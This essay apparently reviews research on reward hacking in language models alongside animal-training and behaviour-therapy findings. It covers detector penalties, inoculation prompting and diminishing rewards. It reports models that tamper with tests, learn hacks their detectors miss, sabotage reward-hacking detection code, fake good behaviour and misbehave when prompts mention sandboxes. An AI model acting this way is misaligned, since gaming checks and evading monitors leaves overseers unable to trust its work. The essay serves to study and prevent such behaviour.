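Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards under the detector with 90% accuracy. A successful hack earns 3.5, but the detector catches 90% of hacks and takes away 3 points each time:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and, at the point where hacking usually took off, had about a 35% chance of earning another 3. The detector also wrongly penalizes 10% of honest attempts:

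0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earns a higher average reward, whereas without a detector it would earn 1.55 and a hack would earn 3.5. In the earlier formula for the one-parameter model, the penalty has made r_T − r_H negative, so the update now reduces hacking. At 70% accuracy, the detector catches fewer hacks and punishes more honest work, so hacking again earns more on average, at 1.4 compared with 0.65 for an honest attempt.

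These averages don't show differences between problems. The training method compares attempts at the same problem, and the model solves some problems much more often than others. Under the 90% detector, a hack earns 0.8 on any problem, but the reward for honest work depends on how often honest attempts at that problem succeed.

| Chance of solving the problem honestly | Average reward for an honest attempt | Average reward for a hack |
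|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.80 |

Hacking still earns more reward on average than trying to solve the problem when the model's chance of solving it, s, is below 20%. For a penalty of this size, the two rewards are equal when the detector's accuracy is 1 − s/2. To make hacking the worse option, the detector must be more than 90% accurate when s is 20%, but only more than 75% when s is 50%. Easier problems should therefore make a mediocre detector more useful, just as the biscuits on the mat meant the dog's owner could use a milder punisher.

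Wong and colleagues found less hacking with easier problems, both with and without a detector. On their standard set, where the model initially scored about 20%, all the runs without a detector ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it initially scored 49%, only 60% of such runs did, and hacking started about 70 training steps later on average. Training for twice as long on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the hacking.

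Larger penalties are another way to make hacking unrewarding, and they did suppress it better. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, the model collapsed in 40% of the runs and gave hardly any correct answers. In those runs it had stopped hacking but wasn't solving the problems either, like the model that received the stricter prompt in *Countdown-Code*.

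The lessons from the programming problems only partly carried over. In the medical environment, hacking fell by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, when more sensitive detectors and easier questions were combined with either a better judge or a different way of using the classifier. For the biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved classifier cut it by only 9.

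### Discarding an attempt instead of penalizing it

Developers can also drop a flagged attempt from training. This withholds reinforcement, as extinction does, without adding a punisher. Even when Wong and colleagues discarded every true hack, as a perfect detector would allow, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs.

The reason is that, under the rule from *Steering RL Training*, an answer that replaces the tests isn't a hack if it also solves the problem. Such answers stayed in training and earned full reward, so training strengthened the habit of replacing the tests along with the correct solution. The discarded hacks did nothing to weaken that habit. An owner would have the same trouble if she let her dog take its own dinner from the counter and stopped it only from taking hers.

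### Why the punished behavior survives

Models trained against a detector can learn to evade it. This resembles a dog stealing when its owner is out, but the cause is different.

The dog can tell whether its owner is there, and it behaves differently when the owner is away. The model in these experiments had no such cue, because the detector checked every attempt and its result affected the reward but didn't appear in the prompt. But a hack the detector missed earned 3.5 and one it caught earned 0.5, so the update favored whatever the missed hacks had in common, without the model needing to represent the detector.

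This also explains why random errors do less damage. A detector that misses one hack in ten at random misses every kind equally often, so its errors don't lead training to favor one kind over another. A realistic detector with the same accuracy may miss one kind nearly every time. Even if that kind is rare at first, training makes it more common, and the detector's accuracy on the model's actual behavior falls.

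If a dog steals food while its owner is in the next room, and she comes only when she hears a noise, she punishes the noisy thefts and the food reinforces the quiet ones. The dog may learn to steal more quietly without knowing what brings her in. Similarly, if developers penalized hacks only on tasks that a model could tell apart from the rest, the model could learn to hack only on the other tasks.

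The children and a released model also differ in what happens after punishment ends. The children were still learning when the teacher stopped interrupting, whereas a released model with fixed parameters keeps whatever restraint the penalty produced, even with the detector switched off. If developers continued training without the detector and left the loophole open, a hack would again earn 3.5, and the habit could return.

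## Can the behavior be confined to a signal?

A dog that steals only when its owner is out has learned to use her absence as a signal. Trainers can also set up such signals on purpose. A behavior is under *stimulus control* if it occurs when a particular signal is present and not otherwise, so whoever controls the signal can largely control the behavior.

In *Don't Shoot the Dog!*, the animal trainer Karen Pryor says one of her methods for getting rid of unwanted behavior is to put it on cue and then never give the cue, as quoted in Time's *8 influence techniques*. She calls this "the dolphin trainer's most elegant method."

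Suppose a dog barks for biscuits. Its owner starts saying "speak" and gives a biscuit only for barking that follows the word. The dog comes to bark reliably on cue, and its barking at other times extinguishes. The owner then seldom says "speak."

The method works because the owner controls the biscuits. She could teach the dog to take food from the counter when she says "take it," but a roast left out at any other time would reinforce taking food without the cue. She would have to keep the counter clear except after the cue, which would solve most of her problem even without the training. Rocking produces its sensation whether or not a signal is present, so a therapist has to make some other consequence depend on the signal.

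### Red cards and green cards

*A Stimulus Control Procedure to Decrease Motor and Vocal Stereotypy* (O'Connor, Prieto and colleagues, 2011) describes Brusa and Richman's (2008) work with an autistic child who played repetitively with string. The child could play freely when a green card was out, but a therapist blocked and redirected the play when a red card was out. The procedure reduced the string play, but Brusa and Richman couldn't tell whether the child was responding to the card or to the therapist's redirection and spoken reminders.

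A common problem is that a therapist who interrupts every attempt under the red card will see less stereotypy under it even if the child never looks at the card. The time before the first attempt is a better measure of whether the card controls the behavior. If it does, the child should hardly start when the red card is out. If the interruptions do, he should start equally soon under both cards and stop only after someone interrupts him.

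In *Establishing control of stereotypy by an antecedent stimulus using punishment*, Haag (2004) measured this time with three adults who had intellectual disabilities. (Doughty and colleagues published what appears to be the same experiment in 2007.) Each session alternated between a "stop" signal, under which stereotypy led to a mild punisher, and a "go" signal, under which it had no arranged consequence. For two of the adults, the punisher was a one-second touch on the hands. For Patrick, whose stereotypy involved markers, the experimenter took the markers away for ten seconds and had him put his hands down. Before training, all three showed stereotypy in well over half of the observation intervals under either signal. The table shows averages from the last six sessions of training.

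| Participant | Intervals with stereotypy, stop | Intervals with stereotypy, go | Share of the period before the first stereotypy, stop | Share of the period before the first stereotypy, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cam | 0.6% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 6.7% |
| Patrick | 0.9% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Tommy | 0.6% | 62.2% | 94.5% | 7.8% |

All three usually held off for most of the stop period, before they could have learned from a punisher which period it was. But some signals were hard to establish. With Cam, colored cards, a wristband and music all failed over 98 sessions. The signals that finally worked were facing a red wall and the experimenter for "stop," and facing a blue wall with his back to the experimenter for "go." The person who would interrupt him was therefore part of the signal, much as the owner is for the dog.

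*Establishing stimulus control of vocal stereotypy displayed by young children with Autism* (Rapp, Patel and colleagues, 2009) reports less success. When a red card was out, the researchers reprimanded two boys for vocal stereotypy and took toys away from a third for it. All three boys vocalized less when the card was out, but the card itself came to inhibit the behavior in only one. Haag had earlier reanalyzed what appear to be the same data and found a long delay before the first stereotypy in fewer than half of the red-card sessions.

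### Whether the signal works alone

After Haag stopped punishing Cam's stereotypy under the stop signal, the stereotypy returned nearly to its original level within 13 sessions. We should expect this, because the sensation was available under both signals and nothing now distinguished them.

Haag then taught Cam and Tommy to ask for the go signal with a picture. A request earned Cam a minute of "go" and Tommy 20 seconds. Stereotypy under the stop signal then stayed low or soon returned to a low level without punishment, but they asked so often that they spent about 70% of each session under "go." When Haag began granting requests only at certain times, stereotypy under the stop signal increased again, and Haag had to bring back the punisher. Tommy's results under that arrangement were similar three months later.

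O'Connor and colleagues also used access to stereotypy as a reward. Diego, an 11-year-old autistic boy, tapped pages and repeated words whenever he had a book. In the first training session, he did this in 54% of the intervals with the red card and 67% of those with the green card. By the third session, the figures were 0% and 100%, and in the last session they were 0% and 83%.

The therapists then left him alone with a book and the red card, without blocking him or giving him food. If he held off for a set time, he got the green card for the rest of the five-minute session. If he didn't, the session ended and he went back to class. At first he lasted about 16 seconds on average, but he eventually reached 4 minutes and 15 seconds, including once in his classroom and once in a public library. *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child* describes a similar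 result with a seven-year-old who wore a red bracelet, though without long-term follow-up.

These results are useful for a family that wants to visit a library, but they don't show that a card can suppress stereotypy without other consequences, since the boys still earned access to stereotypy by holding off. Haag describes a 1996 experiment by Piazza, Hanley and Fisher that comes closer to showing this. The researchers interrupted a person's attempts to eat cigarettes when a purple card was out, and the attempts stayed at zero after the interruptions stopped, even in four new settings. But the person also had free food, which may have helped, and it is unclear how long the effect would have lasted.

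### How inoculation prompting works

Developers try something similar with inoculation prompting, in which they permit an exploit during training so that the model won't misbehave without permission. They also use it for other unwanted behavior, by asking for that behavior in the training prompt.

Trainers begin with examples or tasks that are likely to teach the behavior. In the prompts, they include an instruction that allows or requests it, such as "make the tests pass by any method you like." They then train the model as usual and leave the instruction out when they put the model into use. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version in which each example gets one of three such instructions at random, placed before the user's first message, and the model learns to predict the text of the whole conversation.

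A small extension of the one-parameter model shows how requesting a behavior could prevent it. Let the log-odds of an exploit be u under an ordinary prompt and u + v when the prompt also contains the permission. Training with the permission raises u and v by equal amounts, because they contribute equally to the log-odds. At the start, u is −4.6, so the model exploits in 1% of attempts under an ordinary prompt. Training continues until u + v reaches 4.6, when the model exploits in 99% of attempts under the training prompt.

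If the prompt contains no permission, u has to rise by the full 9.2, and the model then exploits 99% of the time in ordinary use. If the prompt contains a permission that alone already makes the model exploit in 90% of attempts (log-odds of 2.2), training has to add only 2.4. Half of this goes to u, which ends at −3.4, so the model exploits about 3% of the time in ordinary use.

| Prompt during training | Exploit rate under that prompt before training | Exploit rate under that prompt after training | Exploit rate under an ordinary prompt after training |
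|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| With a permission that the model acts on | 90% | 99% | 3% |
| With extra words that the model ignores | 1% | 99% | 50% |

Real networks are far more complicated, but the table suggests that an instruction should inoculate better if it elicits more of the behavior before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation in 2025. It also reports that instructions often fail to elicit harmful behavior, perhaps because the model refuses. The best of ten rewordings of one instruction told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor."

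### Exploits that spread into other misconduct

The best-known test of the method is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding environments from Anthropic's actual training. They first taught a model about possible exploits, through invented documents or prompts, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where those exploits worked. One exploit was to end the test program early with an exit code that indicated success.

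The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

This is the model whose chat-based safety training failed to carry over to agentic tasks, where a model takes actions such as editing files. The failure resembles accidental training with red and green cards. Because the safety training discouraged misconduct only in conversations, the format of the task could become the signal. More varied safety training and preventing the exploits both helped.

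Inoculation prompting also helped. When a single line in the prompt framed the exploits as acceptable, the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still used the exploits in more than 99% of its training attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding it for cheating strengthens both. Using an exploit that the prompt permits is not cheating, so rewarding it should strengthen the other misconduct less.

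This was a large benefit from one added line. But MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the wider misconduct without the permission, so the misconduct may still occur when the permission is present.

### Later tests of the method

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether inoculation keeps the exploit itself from spreading. They trained Qwen3-4B in the setting from *Steering RL Training*, where the model can define the function that tests its code, and again counted only wrong solutions as hacks. They then measured hacking under four prompts without the permission, one of which prohibited hacking.

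| Training | Hacking, range across the four prompts | Problems solved, range across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37–43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

Inoculation reduced hacking only modestly, and the model lost most of what it had gained in programming ability. Results varied widely between runs. In *Countdown-Code*, the method reduced hacking much more, with a similar loss of ability. MacDiarmid and colleagues' more favorable result isn't directly comparable, because they were mainly trying to stop the wider misconduct, such as sabotaging people's work. A model could avoid that and still exploit tests without permission.

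The last method in the table, persona-preserving regularization, was Zhao and colleagues' own. During training, it penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior under its default prompt. The penalty is somewhat like the therapist's second card, because it specifies how the model should behave when the signal is absent.

The effect was clearest when Zhao and colleagues trained models to imitate hacks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Without the new method, Qwen3-4B hacked about 69% of the time under both the training prompt and other prompts. When they mixed in the original model's own answers to the default prompt, the trained model hacked 85% of the time under the training prompt but only 9% under the others. In reinforcement learning, the method almost eliminated hacking even under the training prompt, so there was little hacking left to confine. They suggest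 that the penalty kept the model from trying exploits often enough for reward to strengthen them.

They also asked why some learned behaviors stay confined to their training prompt while others spread. Across 120 trained models, a behavior tended to spread less if the original model represented the training prompt very differently from its default prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Similarly, a dog trainer would avoid a cue that sounds like everyday conversation.

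Earlier training can make a signal less effective at confining the behavior. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to hack under its default prompt before training it to hack under a distinctive one, the gap in hacking rates between the distinctive prompt and the others shrank from 51 percentage points to 6. This is a reason to inoculate before the exploit becomes a general habit.

### When other people can give the cue

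Pryor's method works only if the trainer can stop giving the cue. But anyone who prompts a language model might give the cue, perhaps by accident.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that had learned in training to identify as Hitler. In one experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the models identified as Hitler without that prompt, but they did so 90% of the time with it. Close paraphrases had a similar effect, though deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" prevented the behavior.

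Other misconduct was less well confined to the signal. With a different inoculation prompt, models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. But some apparently harmless instructions raised the rate considerably, including one that asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer who tested only the original inoculation prompt would have missed this increase.

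To make accidental cues less likely, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users can't enter. They trained the token on a frozen copy of the model, used it for inoculation, and removed it before deployment. This reduced reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that the method makes the harmful behavior depend on inputs that users can't enter, instead of deleting it. That may be enough for a deployed model, provided that nothing users can write also triggers the behavior.

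*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows that ordinary words can have this effect. Its models had learned to associate misconduct with an invented token for a quarantined environment. On tests similar to the training data, their misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation, and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. On less similar tests, the quarantine prompt raised the score from 0.17 to 0.37. The words had this effect only in models trained this way. Developers often run legitimate tests in sandboxes, so such a model could behave worst during those tests.

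### A learned signal or a change of meaning

A red card does not affect a child's behavior until the consequences under it differ from those under some other signal. In Diego's first session, for example, stereotypy occurred in more than half of the intervals under either card. Inoculation, by contrast, can work even if every training example contains the permission, so that the model never experiences different consequences with and without it.

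An instruction can do this because the model already understands instructions. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a malicious instruction raised an ordinary Qwen3-4B's acceptance of harmful requests from 0% to 76% without further training. The permission in the second row of the earlier table works the same way. It accounts for most of the exploiting from the start, so training puts little pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the permission. Words that mean nothing to the model gain their effect only through training, and without a contrasting condition, half of the change also appears in ordinary use.

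So stimulus control seems to be a poor comparison for how inoculation starts to work, but it may still describe what the model ends up with. Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a learned signal from a change in what the act means to the model.

Negating the permission is a simple way to test whether a model responds to its meaning. If it does, "you are not in quarantine" shouldn't elicit the behavior that "you are in quarantine" does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* found that negated prompts often still elicited misconduct, although the effect's strength varied widely between training runs. This suggests the models had partly learned to respond to the token itself as a signal.

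Results with paraphrases suggest the opposite. If the signal consisted of particular words, it should stop working when the words change, but paraphrases still worked in *Conditional misalignment*. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. It found that a new prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behavior if it put the model into an internal state similar to the one during training. Similarity of internal states predicted the behavior better than similarity in wording, or in meaning as measured by a separate text-comparison model. The signal may therefore be the internal state, which different sentences can produce and a negation may not cancel. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

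Developers can also add the missing contrast. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the inoculation prompt for examples that contain the unwanted trait and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or negated prompts. For example, a model trained to write in capitals when told to do so is also trained on ordinary writing paired with an instruction not to use capitals. According to the paper's title, this method narrows the range of prompts that trigger the trait. Teaching a signal requires such contrasts, but they should matter little if the permission had changed only the meaning of the act.

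For the coding model, the most direct experiment would train three copies to exploit the same tests equally often. One copy's prompt would permit the exploit, another's would contain a meaningless string, and the third's would be ordinary. Researchers would then test each copy for wider misconduct, including sabotage, with and without the wording of its training prompt. If the permission worked only as a signal, restoring it should bring back the sabotage. If it changed what the exploit meant, restoring it should bring back the exploit but not the sabotage.

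## What stops animals from rewarding themselves without limit?

Several things limit how much reward an animal gives itself, even when no one intervenes. A dog alone with a counter full of food eventually stops eating, and a child who rocks in his bedroom eventually falls asleep. Many interventions work by making one of these limits take effect sooner.

### The limits that interventions rely on

Satiation is the most obvious limit. As a dog eats, food becomes a weaker reinforcer, and the dog becomes less likely to do things that have got it food before. Satiation is therefore a motivating operation, and so is hunger, which has the opposite effects. An owner who feeds her dog before letting it into the kitchen relies on satiation, as does a teacher who gives a child attention throughout the day so that he has less reason to hit himself to get attention.

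Feeding the dog first works only because food loses value as the dog gets full. It doesn't help if the dog visits the counter to make its owner chase it, and it may not help much if the dog is full of kibble and the counter holds a roast. The effect is also temporary, because the dog hasn't learned anything new about the counter and its interest should return when it gets hungry again. A therapist could let a child rock as much as he likes before a lesson, but this would help only if the sensation of rocking also loses value as he rocks.

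The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) distinguishes habituation from fatigue, which goes away with rest. Someone tired of solitaire after several games may enjoy it again the next day, but a joke never regains the effect it had when it was new, because the listener has learned to anticipate it. Habituation often works against trainers, because a child may get bored with a toy but not with rocking. Clinicians and zookeepers can slow it by changing the toys. To reduce rocking through habituation, they would have to make the sensation boring, but it is already about as predictable as a sensation can be.

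Effort is easier to use. A heavy lid on the roasting pan may be enough to make a dog give up. Effort can limit behavior even when the reinforcer is very strong. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, rats that pressed a lever at very high rates to stimulate their own brains would press eight times for one burst of current, but not fifty.

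Injury is a less reliable limit. Zuri, the 10-year-old who restrained herself for most of the day, had injured her head so badly that her retinas had detached, and she was legally blind. Frank-Crawford and colleagues report that another of their participants, Nash, had given himself concussions. If pain alone could stop self-injury, it should have stopped both of them long before they were hurt this badly.

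Still, such children may restrain themselves because self-injury hurts, so clinicians can offer them a better way to restrain themselves. Frank-Crawford and colleagues describe a study by Rooker and Roscoe of someone who held a life vest or stuffed animals between his chin and shoulder. When he tried airplane neck pillows instead, two of them prevented all self-injury during the test.

Self-restraint can also reinforce self-injury, as it apparently did for a 32-year-old woman described in *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions*. She hit her head, pulled her hair and tangled her hands in her clothes. She injured herself more when doing so gave her access to restraint, and less when the experimenters blocked restraint altogether.

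Finally, an animal has competing needs. While a dog is at the counter, it can't sleep, drink or play. Toys, enrichment and rewarded alternatives all rely on this limit, because they give the animal something else to do.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1953, in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, an electrode intended for one part of a rat's brain ended up in another. The experimenters switched on a small current whenever the rat went to a particular corner of its box, and the rat kept going back. Olds and Milner (1954) reported this in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The current seemed to be a reinforcer without the usual limits, since it doesn't fill the stomach as food does.

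Some rats stimulated their own brains almost constantly, but whether a rat did this depended heavily on where the electrode was. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, mentions rats that pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. A teaching handout from ENS Lyon, a French university, gives the more extreme popular version, in which a rat that has learned to stimulate itself does so constantly and no longer even takes the time to eat.

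*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* reports that rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus pressed a lever for brain stimulation up to 10,000 times an hour and continued for hours, stopping only when they were physically exhausted. Rats with electrodes in the olfactory areas of the cortex pressed only about 500 times an hour and usually reached a clear point of satiation.

*Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1956) describes the early brain-stimulation experiments for a general audience. According to the extract on HedWeb's *James Olds*, the first rat given a lever stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. In another test, a rat that hadn't eaten for 24 hours was put on a T-shaped platform with food at both ends. The experimenters stimulated its brain halfway along the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

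Brain stimulation doesn't always outweigh other needs. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* describes an experiment in which thirsty rats often chose stimulation over water right after a burst of current. They did so less often when they were thirstier or when more time had passed since the last burst.

The strength of the brain stimulation matters too. In another experiment, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach a reward. After a day without food, they would accept a shock of 60 to 180 microamperes to get food. The threshold for brain stimulation is the weakest current that has an effect. A rat that wasn't hungry accepted a shock of 60 microamperes for stimulation at twice the threshold and 425 microamperes for stimulation at ten times the threshold. By this measure, the weaker stimulation was no more rewarding than food was to a hungry rat.

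Rats also don't always want as much current as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers. Both delivered the same brief burst of stimulation, but one then raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Two rats, one recorded for six hours and the other for four, switched levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range. They may have had a preferred level, or stronger current may have become unpleasant.

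Ordinary motivating operations also affected self-stimulation at some electrode sites. In parts of the hypothalamus involved in eating, hunger usually made rats stimulate themselves more. Stimulating a nearby area associated with fullness stopped both eating and self-stimulation. At other sites, sex hormones had more influence than hunger. But these effects were often small, so it would be an exaggeration to call the current simply a substitute for food or sex.

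### When the current stops

After Olds's first rat had pressed its lever for half an hour, the experimenter switched off the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Whenever the experimenter turned the current back on and gave it one free burst, the rat started pressing again.

A rat's lever pressing for brain stimulation is hard to satiate, yet it extinguishes quickly when the current stops. Howarth and Deutsch suggested that each burst of current reinforces the last press and also briefly creates the motivation for the next one, which would make the current its own motivating operation. Without current, the rat soon loses its motivation to press, whereas a dog that finds no food on the counter is still hungry.

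*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* supports this idea with an experiment that removed the lever for ten seconds after the current stopped. When the lever came back, the rats pressed it less than they otherwise would have, although they hadn't made any unrewarded presses during the wait. Giving them a few free bursts of current during that time made them press more.

This can't be the whole explanation. When experimenters had regularly removed and returned the lever during training, a delay alone didn't have this effect, which suggests that the rats had come to expect more current after a pause. Extinction also wasn't always rapid. Some monkeys with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, kept pressing many times after the current stopped. They would also press more than 100 times for one burst.

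### Can people reinforce themselves?

The rat got current by pressing the lever, but the experimenter controlled whether the lever worked. A student who promises herself coffee after reading ten pages has no experimenter to withhold it. The psychologist Albert Bandura held that people can nevertheless reinforce themselves. *Educational psychology (2010–2025)* lists three parts of his account: people monitor their performance, evaluate it, and then react to it. On this view, the student can strengthen her habit of reading by rewarding herself only when she meets her standard.

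A student might reward herself with coffee after doing her reading. The behavior analysts Charles Catania and Israel Goldiamond asked what stops her from drinking the coffee without doing the reading. The pigeon in Skinner's demonstration had to raise its head to get food, but the student can go to the kitchen at any time. If she waits, we need to explain what makes her wait, and the coffee may have little to do with it.

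Bandura and Michael Mahoney tried to answer this question through experiments with pigeons and a cocker-poodle cross, which Riggs (1976) describes in *The Functional Role of Self-Administered Consequences*. The animals could reach food from the start, but the experimenters trained them to perform a task before eating, such as pecking a disk or pressing a telegraph key. The dog later had to jump through a hoop. One pigeon still did its task first on nearly all of 1,000 trials after the experimenters had stopped punishing it for eating early. But in general the animals soon stopped doing the task first if they could eat early without punishment, especially when the task required more work.

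Riggs tested this more systematically with 16 pigeons. At the start of each trial, a bird could see the food and reach for it. If it reached before pecking a lit disk, the food disappeared. Half the birds had to peck once and the other half five times. Training continued until the birds broke the rule at most about four times per 50-meal session.

Riggs then let eight of the birds eat whenever they liked. They continued to peck first on many trials, but did so less and less. The birds that had needed one peck took an average of 14.5 sessions to reach one in which they never pecked first, and those that had needed five took about 11. Food had still followed every time they made the previously required pecks. If the birds had been reinforcing their own pecking, it should have continued, but they increasingly ate without pecking.

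Riggs also expected partial reinforcement to make the five-peck birds more persistent if they were reinforcing themselves, and it didn't. This evidence is weaker, because partial reinforcement also had no clear effect on the eight birds that got no food during the test, even though they underwent ordinary extinction. With only four birds in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

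According to Riggs, Catania argued that the peck had become a signal for eating. The bird had learned to tell whether it had already pecked, and to approach the food only if it had. Catania thought "self-discrimination" was a better name for this than "self-reinforcement". He was still arguing with Bandura twenty years later. In *Higher-order behavior classes*, Catania (1995) attributes Bandura's criticisms of behavior analysis largely to misunderstandings, such as confusing theories with the phenomena they explain.

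In people such as the student, the limit may come from others knowing their goals. In *Self reinforcement effects* (Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues, 1985), participants set goals for studying and rewarded themselves for meeting them. This worked when other people knew the goals, but not when the goals were private, and giving oneself the reward added nothing. So if the student tells her roommate that she will read ten pages, she may well read them, whether or not she has the coffee.

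The critics seem to have the stronger argument. But some people follow rules that nobody else knows about, and social pressure poorly explains why someone would play solitaire alone without cheating.

### Ainslie's answer

A solitaire player can win whenever she likes by making an illegal move. According to Ainslie, she plays fair because she has learned that cheating makes the game less interesting. Much of the pleasure of winning depends on an appetite that builds during play, such as suspense or curiosity. If she takes the win too early, there is little appetite to satisfy.

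This also explains why she is tempted. Ainslie argues that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. In the usual formula, a reward of size A after a delay D has a present value of

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose that looking up the answer to a puzzle would give someone a pleasure of 3, while solving it five minutes later would give her 10. With k at 1 per minute, solving it is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, at the moment when she could look. She therefore looks up the answer. Ten minutes earlier, looking was worth 3/11, or about 0.27, and solving was worth 10/16, or about 0.63, so she would have preferred to wait.

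If a puzzle player always gives in and looks at the answer, she keeps using up her appetite on the smaller pleasure, and puzzles soon become dull. A rule against looking protects her appetite, as do obstacles such as a harder puzzle. She could still take the win without the work, but it wouldn't be very rewarding. Ainslie can therefore answer Catania and Goldiamond without bringing in anyone besides the player.

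Ainslie's explanation is more convincing for games and daydreams than for coffee, which tastes much the same whether or not someone has done her reading. It doesn't explain rocking very well either, since the sensation doesn't seem to depend on suspense. And much of his evidence comes from everyday life and fiction. He cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which people enjoyed unexplained gifts more than gifts that were explained immediately, but that shows only that curiosity can prolong a pleasure.

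The limit can fail. Ainslie points out that video game designers can keep supplying surprises, which renews a player's appetite for hours. He thinks this is why such games can be addictive even though they deliver no drug.

### A reward signal without an appetite

The standard policy-gradient update has no equivalent of satiation. If the baseline is the same, a reward of 1 counts as much on the millionth attempt as on the first. Once a model tampers in every attempt and always scores 1, the baseline also reaches 1 and the updates shrink to nothing. The model then stops learning but keeps tampering, unlike a dog, which stops eating when it has had enough food.

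The other limits, effort and injury, are also weak or missing in these models. In Thaman's benchmark, o3 avoided most of the work by copying an answer file, so the exploit took less effort than solving the task. Injury has no clear counterpart. By the end of Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi had little ability to solve new problems honestly, but this did not lower the reward it got for tampering.

Developers could try to build an artificial limit, such as a maximum reward. But the rewards in Africa and Ting's experiment and in Wu and Tang's already had a maximum, and models still learned to tamper. A maximum limits how much reward a model can get by tampering, but it doesn't make honest work earn as much.

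To remove the advantage of cheating, developers would have to cap the reward at a level that honest attempts reliably reach. For instance, if they gave full reward to any program that compiled, a model that could write such programs would gain nothing by rewriting the tests, but it would also gain nothing by solving the problem.

Another possibility is to make a reward shrink each time it is repeated, much as food becomes less rewarding to a dog as it eats. This should work against exploits that depend on repetition, such as stepping back and forth onto one rewarded square in Çağatan and Zhao's racing game. If the first visit earned 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total could never exceed 2, so a completed lap worth 5 would always be better than revisiting the square.

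A coding model that rewrites its tests needs to succeed only once per task, so it would never reach the smaller rewards. Developers could reduce the reward for passing tests as training goes on, but this would also reduce the reward for honest passes, because the grader can't distinguish them from tampered ones. With the group method from *DeepSeekMath*, the reduction would change almost nothing, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink in proportion to the reward. An exploit that is the only success in its group has the same advantage whether it earns 1 or 0.1.

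Satiation is specific to one kind of reward, so an owner whose dog is full of food may still be able to train it with a game or a walk. A model's update, by contrast, usually depends on a single number, so reducing that number doesn't make another kind of reward relatively more attractive.

Developers could get closer to satiation by rewarding several things separately, with diminishing returns for each. Suppose the tests and an independent reviewer each score a program from 0 to 1. A model that tampers with the tests gets 1 from the tests and 0 from the reviewer, while a model that works honestly gets 0.3 from each.

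| Total reward | Tampering with the tests | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Sum of their square roots | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The square root makes the first part of each score worth more than the rest, so honest work now scores higher than tampering. But this fix is fragile. If the reviewer gave the tampered program just 0.1, its total would rise to about 1.32 and tampering would again score higher. A model that could also tamper with the reviewer's score would get 2.

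None of the training experiments by Africa and Ting, Wu and Tang, Khalifa and colleagues, or Wong and colleagues made the reward diminish with repetition. A simple test would train two copies of a model on the racing game, one with a constant reward for each visit to the square and one with a reward that halves each time. If only the second copy learned to complete laps, researchers could try the two-score version on programming problems, where diminishing rewards are less certain to help.

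### What AI trainers can do that animal trainers can't

Developers who save a model's parameters at regular intervals can restore a version from before its first exploit, which an owner can't do with a dog after its first theft. The restored version never had the later updates, so this is more thorough than extinction or retraining, which can leave some of the earlier learning behind. But the developers also lose anything useful the model learned after that version was saved, and if they resume training without closing the loophole, the model may well discover it again.

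Developers first have to find out when the exploit began. If they kept the rollouts and scores, they can search for the first successful edit to a test file. By contrast, a dog's owner may find only an empty plate, and a clinician can observe only a small part of a child's day. Developers can also replay a task from the same starting point, changing only the grader or a sentence in the prompt. They can switch off learning while they investigate, so that a thousand test attempts don't form a habit.

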